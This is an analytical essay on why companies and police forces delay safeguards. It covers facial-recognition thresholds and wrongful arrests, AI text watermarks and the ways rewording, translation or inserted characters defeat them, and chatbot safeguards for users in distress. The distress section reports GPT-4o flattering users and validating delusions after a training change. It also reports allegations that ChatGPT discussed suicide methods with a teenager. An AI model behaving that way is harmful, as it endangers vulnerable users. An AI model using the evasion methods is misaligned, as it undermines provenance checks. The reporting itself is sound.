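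No one has published k for real police images. The best evidence on actual results comes from Scotland, where the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) counted 57 matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24, or 1.5%. This is far below 56%, probably because the Scottish figure counts only matches that an officer accepted. Scotland may also be unusual, since its low-quality custody photos make Scottish suspects harder to find. The Scottish force collected no data on whether the searches worked, but its staff agreed that they were useful, especially in child abuse cases.

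Demand was the most likely obstacle to keeping the higher threshold, but the evidence is weaker than for Instagram's private accounts. Meta mainly lost users, whereas losing a correct lead can mean another victim. That reduces H, the net harm prevented, as well as raising the deployer's cost. If k was close to 25%, the higher threshold probably did more harm than good, and the police lacked a technique that was both fair and useful. If k was closer to 93%, they gave up a good measure to keep receiving many lists that were mostly worthless. Most wrong candidates do no harm, because an officer dismisses them at a glance. If one useless list in 1,000 led to a police visit, the first row would mean about ten fewer visits each month.

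However, detectives gained from every correct match, while the harm from a wrong one fell on somebody in the database who had no say in the threshold and probably didn't know about the search. The forces could point to an immediate drop in leads, but nobody had a comparable count of misidentified people. When an MP asked the Home Office for an estimate of misidentifications in January 2026, Jones did not give one.

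The laboratory's test also suggested a possible compromise. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced wrong candidates for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2% of searches, while the share of people found fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Published accounts of the decision do not mention any trial of an intermediate setting. The highest setting, 0.90, had its own unfairness, as the software found 99% of the Asian men in the database but only 83% of the Black men. This lower rate would disadvantage Black victims whose attackers were also Black.

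### Whether officers catch the errors

The defence of the lower threshold depends on human review. Officers must treat a match as intelligence that can guide an investigation, not as evidence. This rule is sound in principle, but it relies on officers following it, and a tired reviewer who sees a convincing lookalike has little reason to doubt the match. A larger database increases this risk because it contains more convincing lookalikes.

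His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on these checks in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the report found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and that some made too few further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users had also searched with blurred images or images containing several faces.

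CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, also reports that forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why, and that they had kept custody photos they should have deleted. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold change. The 74% figure may cover other databases as well, but it does not suggest that the police had returned to a strict setting.

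Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database up to November 2025, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey. Two months later, police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case that POST links to the technology. The earlier lack of reports is weak evidence of safety if forces did not reliably record when a search led them to a suspect.

In 2025, the inspectorate itself urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. More searches produce more correct matches but also more candidates to review, and officers with less time per candidate will probably make more mistakes.

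London's live cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, suggest that police can value a tool that gives few false alarms. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. A comparison with searches of the national database favours the cameras, because their lists are far shorter and most people who walk past are not on them. But officers have good reason to follow up alerts when more than 99% are correct, and little reason to follow up a list of possible matches that may contain nobody relevant.

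### Amazon's 99% threshold

American police forces had the same problem with Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, which had a default similarity threshold of 80%. In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used that default to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches.

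Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting, 80%. Amazon recommended 99% for police work and reported finding no misidentifications at that level in a test with more than 850,000 faces. These percentages are similarity scores, not the chance that a match is right. The ACLU's test produced 28 errors in about 13 million comparisons, or roughly one in 480,000. At that rate, a search of 19 million photos would return about 40 wrong people.

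Amazon's advice was not binding. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's first police customers, told Gizmodo in January 2019 that it neither set nor used a threshold. Its system showed investigators the five most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. The office relied on its officers to reject bad matches, much as the British police do.

Amazon could have made 99% the default for police accounts, or refused to sell them a version without it. Either change would have needed very little engineering, but a strict default might have lost Amazon some police customers, since a detective who wants five faces to look through could reasonably have preferred a competitor. As with Instagram's opt-in settings, Amazon could point to a protective option that its customers were not using. In June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, public pressure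 rather than better software led Amazon to suspend police use of its face-matching service for a year. It extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021.

### Wrongful arrests and the Detroit settlement

The best-documented wrongful arrests in America involved other companies' software, and a higher threshold might not have prevented all of them. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A search using a poor still from the shop's camera had returned his old driving licence photo, but only as the ninth most likely match.

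The state police report on the search warned in capital letters that it was an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. Detroit detectives then put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft. She picked him out. Her choice added little independent evidence, because a face search selects people who resemble the suspect, and a witness who then chooses the closest match may only be repeating the software's mistake.

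Much the same happened to Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in February 2023 for a carjacking. The victim had picked her photo from a line-up after a face search. Detroit's policy since 2019 had been to treat matches only as leads. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey over a crime committed about 30 miles from where he had been. Police in Georgia held Randal Reid for almost a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. All four are Black.

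Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a face search followed by a line-up. They may hold a line-up after a search only if other evidence connects the person to the crime. The city also had to train its officers and review every case since 2017 in which it had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

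The settlement required no new technique, and complying with it mainly takes detectives' time. Detroit already had a weaker version of the rule, which officers did not reliably follow, so low demand for such checks is a convincing explanation for the earlier failures. Poor training may explain part of them, but a police force that cared enough could have trained its officers better. The settlement gave the city a reason to care because a judge can now enforce the city's promises.

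The settlement binds only Detroit. In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that officers in 15 police departments across 12 states had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence against them. Only about a dozen wrongful arrests are known, against a very large number of searches. The true number is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much, because police and prosecutors often don't tell defendants that a face search led to them. In 2020, James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said that the software used on its own would fail to solve a case 95 to 97% of the time. Software that fails this often can still be useful for finding leads, but only if officers check them.

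### Better software and the planned British law

Better software has made choosing a threshold less difficult. In December 2019, the American standards institute NIST published tests of 189 algorithms, many of which wrongly matched pairs of Black or Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces. But in database searches, a few algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, showed no detectable gap in false positives.

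Britain upgraded its national database in 2021 with software from a different supplier, the German company Cognitec. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were still using version 5.5, which dates from 2020, in late 2025, although Cognitec had reached version 5.9 and NIST had recorded improvements in the meantime. An update could have reduced the bias without losing the police so many leads. Replacing software in a national police system takes time and testing, which may explain some of the delay, but five years is a long time for a known type of problem.

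Some gaps between demographic groups remain. CaraComp cites research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, on the system that performed best as of March 2025. The system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These are two extreme groups, and a ratio this large can arise when both rates are tiny. But in a search of millions of photos, even a tiny rate can produce many false matches.

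The Home Office has chosen an Idemia algorithm for its new national service. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the National Physical Laboratory found that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm identified everyone who was in the test database and returned no false matches for any group. If this holds for street images and 19 million photos, the police will no longer have to choose between fairness and leads. That is far from certain, because the old software also performed almost perfectly on the laboratory's photos when no threshold applied.

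In December 2025, the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. In March 2026, Jones said the tests would take place "in the coming months" and mentioned £26 million for the new system. By 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said the algorithm would be available for forces to roll out from 2027. That is about three years after the department first saw the draft findings.

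The same announcement promised a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Police chiefs would then have an outside body to heed as well as their own detectives. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner asked who would judge whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he published the statement on 17 November.

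## Watermarks for AI-written text

A text watermark should be easier to detect than a resemblance between two photos of a face, because the company that runs the language model plants the pattern itself. OpenAI had a working text watermark by about 2023 but did not release it, while Google built one into its Gemini chatbot in 2024.

### Marking and counting words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark makes that choice depend on a secret key.

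In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed in 2023, the key marks part of the vocabulary before each token, say half of it. The model raises the scores of the marked tokens slightly, so it favours them when several would do. The key marks a different half at the next step, so no word is favoured throughout and readers notice nothing. A detector with the same key works out which tokens had a mark at each step and counts how many of them the text contains. It then calculates

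z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the length of the text in words, γ is the share of the vocabulary that the key marks, and G is the number of marked words in the text. Text written without the watermark would contain γT marked words on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. For a 200-word text with γ at 0.5, the average is 100 marked words and the standard deviation is about 7.07. If the detector counts 140, z is 40 divided by 7.07, or about 5.7. Roughly one unwatermarked text in 100 million would score that high.

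Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 70% of the words in a 50-word answer are marked, as in the example above, z is only 2.8, and about one unmarked text in 300 would score at least that high. How strongly the model favors marked words matters even more than length. If only 55% of the words were marked, reaching a z of 5.7 would take about 3,200 words.

Watermarks are harder to detect in predictable text because the model has few real choices of word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which has only one correct next word. Suppose the model has a real choice at only 40 of the 200 words and picks a marked word in 28 of those cases. The other 160 words contain about 80 marked ones by chance, so G is 108 and z is 1.1. About one in eight texts without a watermark would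 score that high. Computer code, mathematics and short factual answers all have this problem.

### The detector OpenAI did not release

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on safety research at OpenAI, described a subtler method in November 2022. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes his proposal to select each token "pseudorandomly", with a key known only to the model's owner. The model's probabilities stay the same, but a number generated with the key replaces the random number used to select a token. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game is otherwise the same, but anyone who knows pi can check afterwards where the moves came from.

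In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermarking tool but had not released it. According to the summary in The Decoder (2024), staff had debated the project for about two years, the tool had been ready for about a year, and releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". The method was reportedly 99.9% effective when given enough text. A term paper is probably long enough, but many emails and short answers are not.

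Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the newspaper's account of two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. In the first, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. The first survey suggests that the public thought H, the net harm prevented, was positive, and the second suggests that C, the cost to OpenAI, could be large. However, people often threaten to leave a service and then stay, so 30% probably overestimates the loss.

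In June 2024, OpenAI decided to look into less controversial options. It also wanted a plan by autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation. Without one, "we risk credibility as responsible actors", according to an internal document.

### Testing OpenAI's reasons

In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool*, OpenAI explained that the method was "technically promising", but that it was weighing how easily people could get around it and how it might affect groups such as non-English speakers while it researched alternatives. The company gave more detail in an August 2024 update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024).

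OpenAI wrote that the watermark held up well against local changes, but that translating the text or having another model reword it made evasion "trivial". Users could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters. This works on methods that use the preceding tokens to decide which words to mark, because deleting the characters changes those tokens and the detector then looks for the wrong marks.

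Outside research largely supports OpenAI on this point. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reviews studies in which rewording by a second model greatly weakened watermarks and translation removed them. Rewriting by hand is less effective because people tend to leave phrases intact. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports that after strong human paraphrasing, a detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. A student would therefore probably escape detection by having another chatbot reword a long essay, but could still be caught after rewriting it by hand.

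A watermark can still identify AI-written text that people don't reword. Brookings thought it realistic to make evasion hard enough that people could identify most text from popular models, but expected watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings. A watermark could help a teacher mark 30 essays, but would do little against a government's propaganda team. OpenAI's objection therefore lowers H, but not to zero. The watermark OpenAI launched in 2026 has the same weakness, so that weakness alone cannot explain why it didn't launch one in 2024.

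Researchers have found that some AI detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often than native ones, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that this finding concerns classifiers. Classifiers look for predictable wording, and a limited vocabulary makes wording more predictable. A watermark detector looks for a key, so someone who never used ChatGPT has no particular reason to fear it.

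OpenAI worried that a watermark might make it look shameful for people whose first language isn't English to get writing help from a chatbot. This could happen even if every detection were correct. If a chemist writes a paper in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it, the chatbot chooses every English word, and a journal editor who sees the test result may wrongly conclude that she didn't do the work. This is a serious drawback, but it depends on who has the detector and how they use it. OpenAI's staff had discussed giving the detector directly to teachers, or to companies that help schools identify AI-written work. The company could also have started with a small group of researchers, as it did two years later.

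OpenAI also warned that even a low false positive rate would produce many mistakes across a large volume of text. At a rate of 1%, checking 10 million human-written essays would produce 100,000 false positives. But the deployer can choose a stricter threshold. At a z of 5.7, the formula predicts less than one false positive in 10 million essays, and a long, unedited watermarked essay could still score above the threshold. Real error rates would be somewhat higher, because the formula treats every word as independent, but people repeat phrases.

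Alternatives to watermarks have had mixed results. OpenAI was interested in signed metadata, a cryptographic label that cannot produce false positives, but the label is lost when someone copies the text into another document. Classifiers, which need no watermark, have improved more. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because it was inaccurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four, and the commercial program Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It remained largely accurate on passages of under 50 words and on text that other software had altered to seem human. If it does as well in ordinary use, a watermark adds less today than it would have in 2023.

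OpenAI's update also said its teams had prioritized images and audio because they considered them riskier. The company followed that order in 2026, adding watermarks to images in May, audio in July and text in October, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Those priorities would be a good reason to delay the text tool if it still needed a lot of work, but a poor one if it really could have been released at the press of a button.

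### Google's SynthID

Google's method, SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a small tournament. The system draws several candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities and gives each a value computed from the key and the preceding tokens. It then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher value from each pair, repeating until one is left. To test a text, the detector recomputes each token's value and averages the results. The average is higher if the text has the watermark.

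The simplest version draws two candidate words and has one round. If the model is evenly split between "overcast" and "grey", the two draws match half the time and the key has no influence; when they differ, the key determines which word is used. If one word has a probability of 90%, the draws differ only 18% of the time, and at 99%, only about 2%. Averaged over many contexts, each word still appears as often as it would without the watermark. Further rounds strengthen the signal.

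Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers, compared ratings across nearly 20 million responses, and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs up or thumbs down. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google ran the test itself, published only totals, and used a setting that leaves the probabilities for each response unchanged, so equal quality was guaranteed by design. The test is therefore better evidence that the software worked as planned than that any text watermark would preserve quality.

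This design weakens the watermark's signal. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, with the threshold set for 1% false positives. The detector caught 39% of prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On programming problems it did little better than chance, and more than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Watermarked programs were as likely to work as unwatermarked ones on one model and 3.1 percentage points less likely on the other. Google also offers a trained detector, which may do better than the simple average that Nemecek and colleagues used.

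### Why the two firms decided differently

Google and OpenAI had methods from the same family, so their decisions probably differed because of what each expected to gain or lose. OpenAI asked users in a survey whether they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark, while Google tested whether users liked watermarked answers as much as unwatermarked ones. Most people in Google's test presumably didn't know about the watermark, so it gave them no reason to leave. OpenAI later ran similar tests in ChatGPT and saw no change in thumbs-down ratings or other product measures, according to its guidance on provenance signals. These results suggest that the watermark itself does almost nothing to put users off, and that most of C comes from their fear of getting caught.

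Google could keep that fear low because it could watermark text without letting people check for the watermark. As of September 2026, no public tool could test text from Gemini for the watermark, Nemecek and colleagues report, so a student who handed in a Gemini essay ran little risk of a teacher detecting it this way. OpenAI's tool was controversial largely because teachers might have used it. Google's decision was therefore easier than the one OpenAI refused to make, but it also did less for the public.

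Losing some chatbot users would also have hurt OpenAI more than Google, because ChatGPT was OpenAI's main product, whereas Google earned most of its money from advertising. This explanation is plausible, but neither company has published the reasoning that would confirm it.

A better test is to compare what OpenAI does in different regions. It now marks ChatGPT's text by default in the European Union, where the law requires it, but not elsewhere. The technique is the same everywhere, so it cannot explain the difference. But a company that thought watermarks were useless would also adopt them only where the law required it. Demand was the most likely obstacle in 2024, though the case is weaker than the one for Instagram's private accounts, where Meta had estimated how many unwanted contacts the change would stop. Google has used a text watermark for two years, but neither it nor anyone else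 has published an estimate of how much cheating or deception one prevents.

### The limit on any single firm

A company can watermark only the text its own models write. Suppose 60% of students who cheat use one company's chatbot, 70% of those hand in the text without rewording it, and the detector catches 80% of the students who don't reword. The detector would then catch about 34% of all the cheaters. If a third of the cheaters using that chatbot switched to a rival without a watermark, the figure would fall to about 22%, and the company would lose customers. Willison concluded that a watermark from one company among many was "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage".

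The competitive part of this problem would shrink if all firms adopted watermarks together. The 30% in OpenAI's survey were responding to a scenario in which a rival did not use them. Suppose a firm gains 2 from watermarking its text, but loses 4 if it acts alone and 1 if its rivals do the same. Then no firm will go first, even with a more accurate detector, although all of them would accept a common rule.

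A rule that required every large company to watermark its text would still miss people who are willing to make a little effort, because they could use open-weight models. Software adds a watermark as it picks tokens, and with an open-weight model that happens on a computer the user controls. Google has published its watermarking code, so anyone who runs such a model can add a watermark, but nobody can force them to. The model does not have to be among the best to write a passable school essay.

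### Who marks text in late 2026

Three of the largest developers now put watermarks in at least some of their text.

| Company | Method | Text covered | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | All Claude models released after 2 August 2026, worldwide | Public detection service promised in August |
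| OpenAI | textGrain, its own method | ChatGPT in the EU, and API customers anywhere who switch it on | Approved researchers and similar institutions |

Anthropic's users cannot turn the watermark off. It applies on the web, in the API (which lets other companies' software use the model), in the coding tool Claude Code and on partners' cloud services, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic said it was marking text worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. With such a method, it might have made the same choice as OpenAI.

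The announcement also gave a rough idea of how users react when they know about a watermark. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the business press reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions, and a tool that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had shown that it worked. Nobody has published the number of cancellations, so these reactions don't show whether OpenAI's 30% was realistic.

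OpenAI announced textGrain on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that the company has no plans to make its detector public for now because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

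Meta and Microsoft have also agreed to the European rules, according to Information Age. About 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice, which accepts watermarking as one way to mark text and exempts code snippets and anything under 200 tokens. Each company that uses a watermark has its own keys, and there is no shared detector, so a teacher who wanted to check an essay thoroughly would need access to every company's detector.

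### How well the new watermarks survive

Rijo reports that at a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector finds textGrain in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, but in far fewer mathematical passages. When OpenAI tested translations of the same 500 prompts, it detected the watermark in 69.0% of the Spanish answers but only 42.2% of the Romanian ones. It later strengthened the watermark for languages with lower detection rates.

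Changing a quarter of the words cuts detection to 17%, according to Rijo. This steep drop is easier to understand if the marks depend on the preceding words. Suppose the detector can read a word's mark only if that word and the four before it are unchanged. Changing a quarter of the words at random would then leave about 24% of the marks readable and lower the z-score in the earlier example from 5.7 to about 1.3.

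OpenAI gave up some robustness for more varied answers. With Aaronson's method, the same key and the same prompt tend to produce the same answer. In textGrain, the key selects one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, and the model then chooses at random from that set. The sets average to the model's original probabilities. OpenAI wanted more control over the balance between detection and variety than SynthID allows, and reports that textGrain detected a similar or higher share of watermarked samples in its tests.

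Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculated how much this weakens detection when people edit the text heavily. In a text of n tokens, let n^−p be the share that still carries the watermark, and n^−q the chance that the next token isn't the most likely one. They proved that with a fixed number of probability sets, no test can reliably detect textGrain if p + q is more than 1/2. With Aaronson's method, detection remains possible as long as 2p + q is less than 1, a looser condition. For 10,000 tokens and a 10% chance that the next token isn't the most likely one, detecting textGrain requires roughly 10% of the tokens to keep their watermark, compared with roughly 3% for Aaronson's method. These figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate only the scale of the difference.

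The loss may be avoidable, since Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also built a simple watermark that keeps as much randomness as textGrain but remains detectable in cases where textGrain does not. They traced the problem to textGrain's limited number of probability sets and found that detection can become easier as that number grows.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this on the real products. OpenAI plans to publish textGrain as open source, but its technical report came without code, so *TextSeal2* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, had to rebuild the method from the description and choose some of the settings. Nemecek and colleagues asked companies to release matched samples of text with and without the watermark, which would settle the argument over quality. A company could produce them by changing one configuration setting, but none had released any by September 2026.

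## Safeguards for chatbot users in distress

Distress is harder to detect than a watermark because users can express it in any words. OpenAI had classifiers to detect it by early 2025, and much of the dispute since then has been about how little the company did with the results.

### What existed in early 2025

A classifier can score every message for self-harm risk, but the score has no effect unless the provider attaches a response to it, which can range from showing a helpline number to calling the police. The formula for removal thresholds in content moderation also gives a threshold for each of these responses. If showing the number to someone who doesn't need it does a thousandth as much harm as withholding it from someone who does, the provider should show it whenever the risk exceeds about 0.1%. The threshold should be higher for ending the conversation, and higher still for calling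 the police.

Scoring messages one at a time misses people whose distress shows only gradually. A system has to analyze the whole conversation to tell whether a request for help with a farewell letter comes from someone who is changing jobs or from someone who has spent the past hour writing about death.

| Measure | At OpenAI in early 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring messages for risk | Running, according to a lawsuit | Thresholds under revision in August 2025 |
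| Detecting a pattern across messages or chats | No known use for self-harm | Announced in May 2026 |
| Redirecting or ending a chat | Helpline referrals, but no forced endings, according to the lawsuit | Sensitive chats moved to safer models by October 2025 |
| Break reminders | None | August 2025 |
| Age estimation | None | Still in development in October 2025 |
| Parental controls | None | September 2025 |
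| Human review and police referral | For threats to others, by June 2025 at the latest | Looser criteria by February 2026 |

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the measures in use that August. Since early 2023, the company had trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and suggest professional help. Classifiers blocked replies that broke these rules. A small team reviewed chats in which users seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, and could ban the account or alert the police. OpenAI did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

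Most of the missing measures did not have to be invented. Instagram launched a break reminder in 2021, almost four years before ChatGPT got the "gentle nudges" that eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* describes. Users can dismiss a nudge as easily in a chatbot as on Instagram, so its absence probably did little harm. Age estimation is harder, and OpenAI (2025) still called it a long-term project in October, but a provider doesn't need it for a user who has already stated their age.

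### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during training, several reward signals score the model's answers and OpenAI adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

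In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. Reducing the main signal's weight below about 57% can therefore teach the model to flatter, even if no one intends it.

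Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety checks and an A/B test with a small number of users, and experienced staff tried the model by hand. The automated test results were mostly good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. No launch test measured flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the new version on the basis of the automated and A/B test results, despite the testers' impressions.

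The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A New York Times investigation, for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, is more critical of OpenAI. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and that the company overruled it when A/B tests showed users kept coming back. OpenAI wrote only that users liked the model. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI's A/B tests record ratings as well as patterns of use.

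Return visits are a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for people. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise. They were also more likely to say they would use it again, so an A/B test that counts return visits will tend to favour flattery.

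OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. Only the new tests required technical work. The other changes are rules about which evidence should decide a launch, and OpenAI could have adopted them earlier. The testers' warning was vague, though, and a company that held back every update that seemed slightly off to someone would rarely release one. OpenAI had no test for flattery mainly because it had not treated flattery as dangerous enough to need one.

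The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, according to the report. This count doesn't show how many of them would have had a crisis anyway. The April update also can't be the whole explanation, because most users had it for only a few days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces one of the first signs of trouble to March, when OpenAI's leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did.

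### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. He used earlier versions of GPT-4o, so withdrawing the update could not have fixed whatever went wrong in his conversations. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son Adam's messages for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day using ChatGPT. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

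These figures come from the family, and OpenAI disputes their conclusions. But if the scores existed at the time, OpenAI could have identified him without a better classifier, just by counting his flagged messages. The complaint also describes a detection failure, in which the last image he uploaded, the most alarming of all, scored 0%. A system that took the previous months into account would probably have rated it differently.

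The Raines also blame two changes to ChatGPT's rules. In May 2024, they allege, OpenAI stopped telling the model to refuse to discuss suicide and instead told it to give users room to feel heard and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025 it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. The family says OpenAI wanted to increase engagement. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid flat refusals, which are cruel to someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts. But a chatbot can keep listening and still refuse to discuss methods, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed them in detail.

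On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI admitted that its models' safety training can weaken in long conversations. It wrote that ChatGPT may suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but "after many messages" may give an answer that breaks its rules. The complaint cites OpenAI's own tests of how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. In those tests, the model scored 100% on single questions and 73.5% on conversations.

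Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If it handles each dangerous request correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one bad answer in 100 requests is 63%. In practice, mistakes cluster, because once a model has gone along with a user, that reply becomes part of the input for its next one. In 2025, companies did not yet know how to make models reliable over long conversations, but they could test for this reliability by writing test conversations as well as test questions.

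According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said in its reply to the lawsuit that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that he had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him. The earlier risk factors are relevant to what caused his death, but they are a weak argument against intervening, because such measures are for people already at risk.

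The hundred referrals show that one measure was running but wasn't enough on its own. The complaint alleges that Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. If this is accurate, the number of referrals hardly matters, and a message to his parents might have done more good than another helpline number.

The family asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to chats about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Within about a week, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, and it introduced them that September. OpenAI said the work was already under way, so the lawsuit may only have hastened it. Even so, the release came so soon after the lawsuit that the controls probably didn't depend on a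 scientific breakthrough.

The danger was publicly known well before Adam died. In 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son became emotionally attached to a chatbot and took his own life, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports. That early ruling did not establish that Character.AI had caused the death, but it gave every chatbot provider a reason to expect similar lawsuits, which raises B, the deployer's benefit from adopting a measure.

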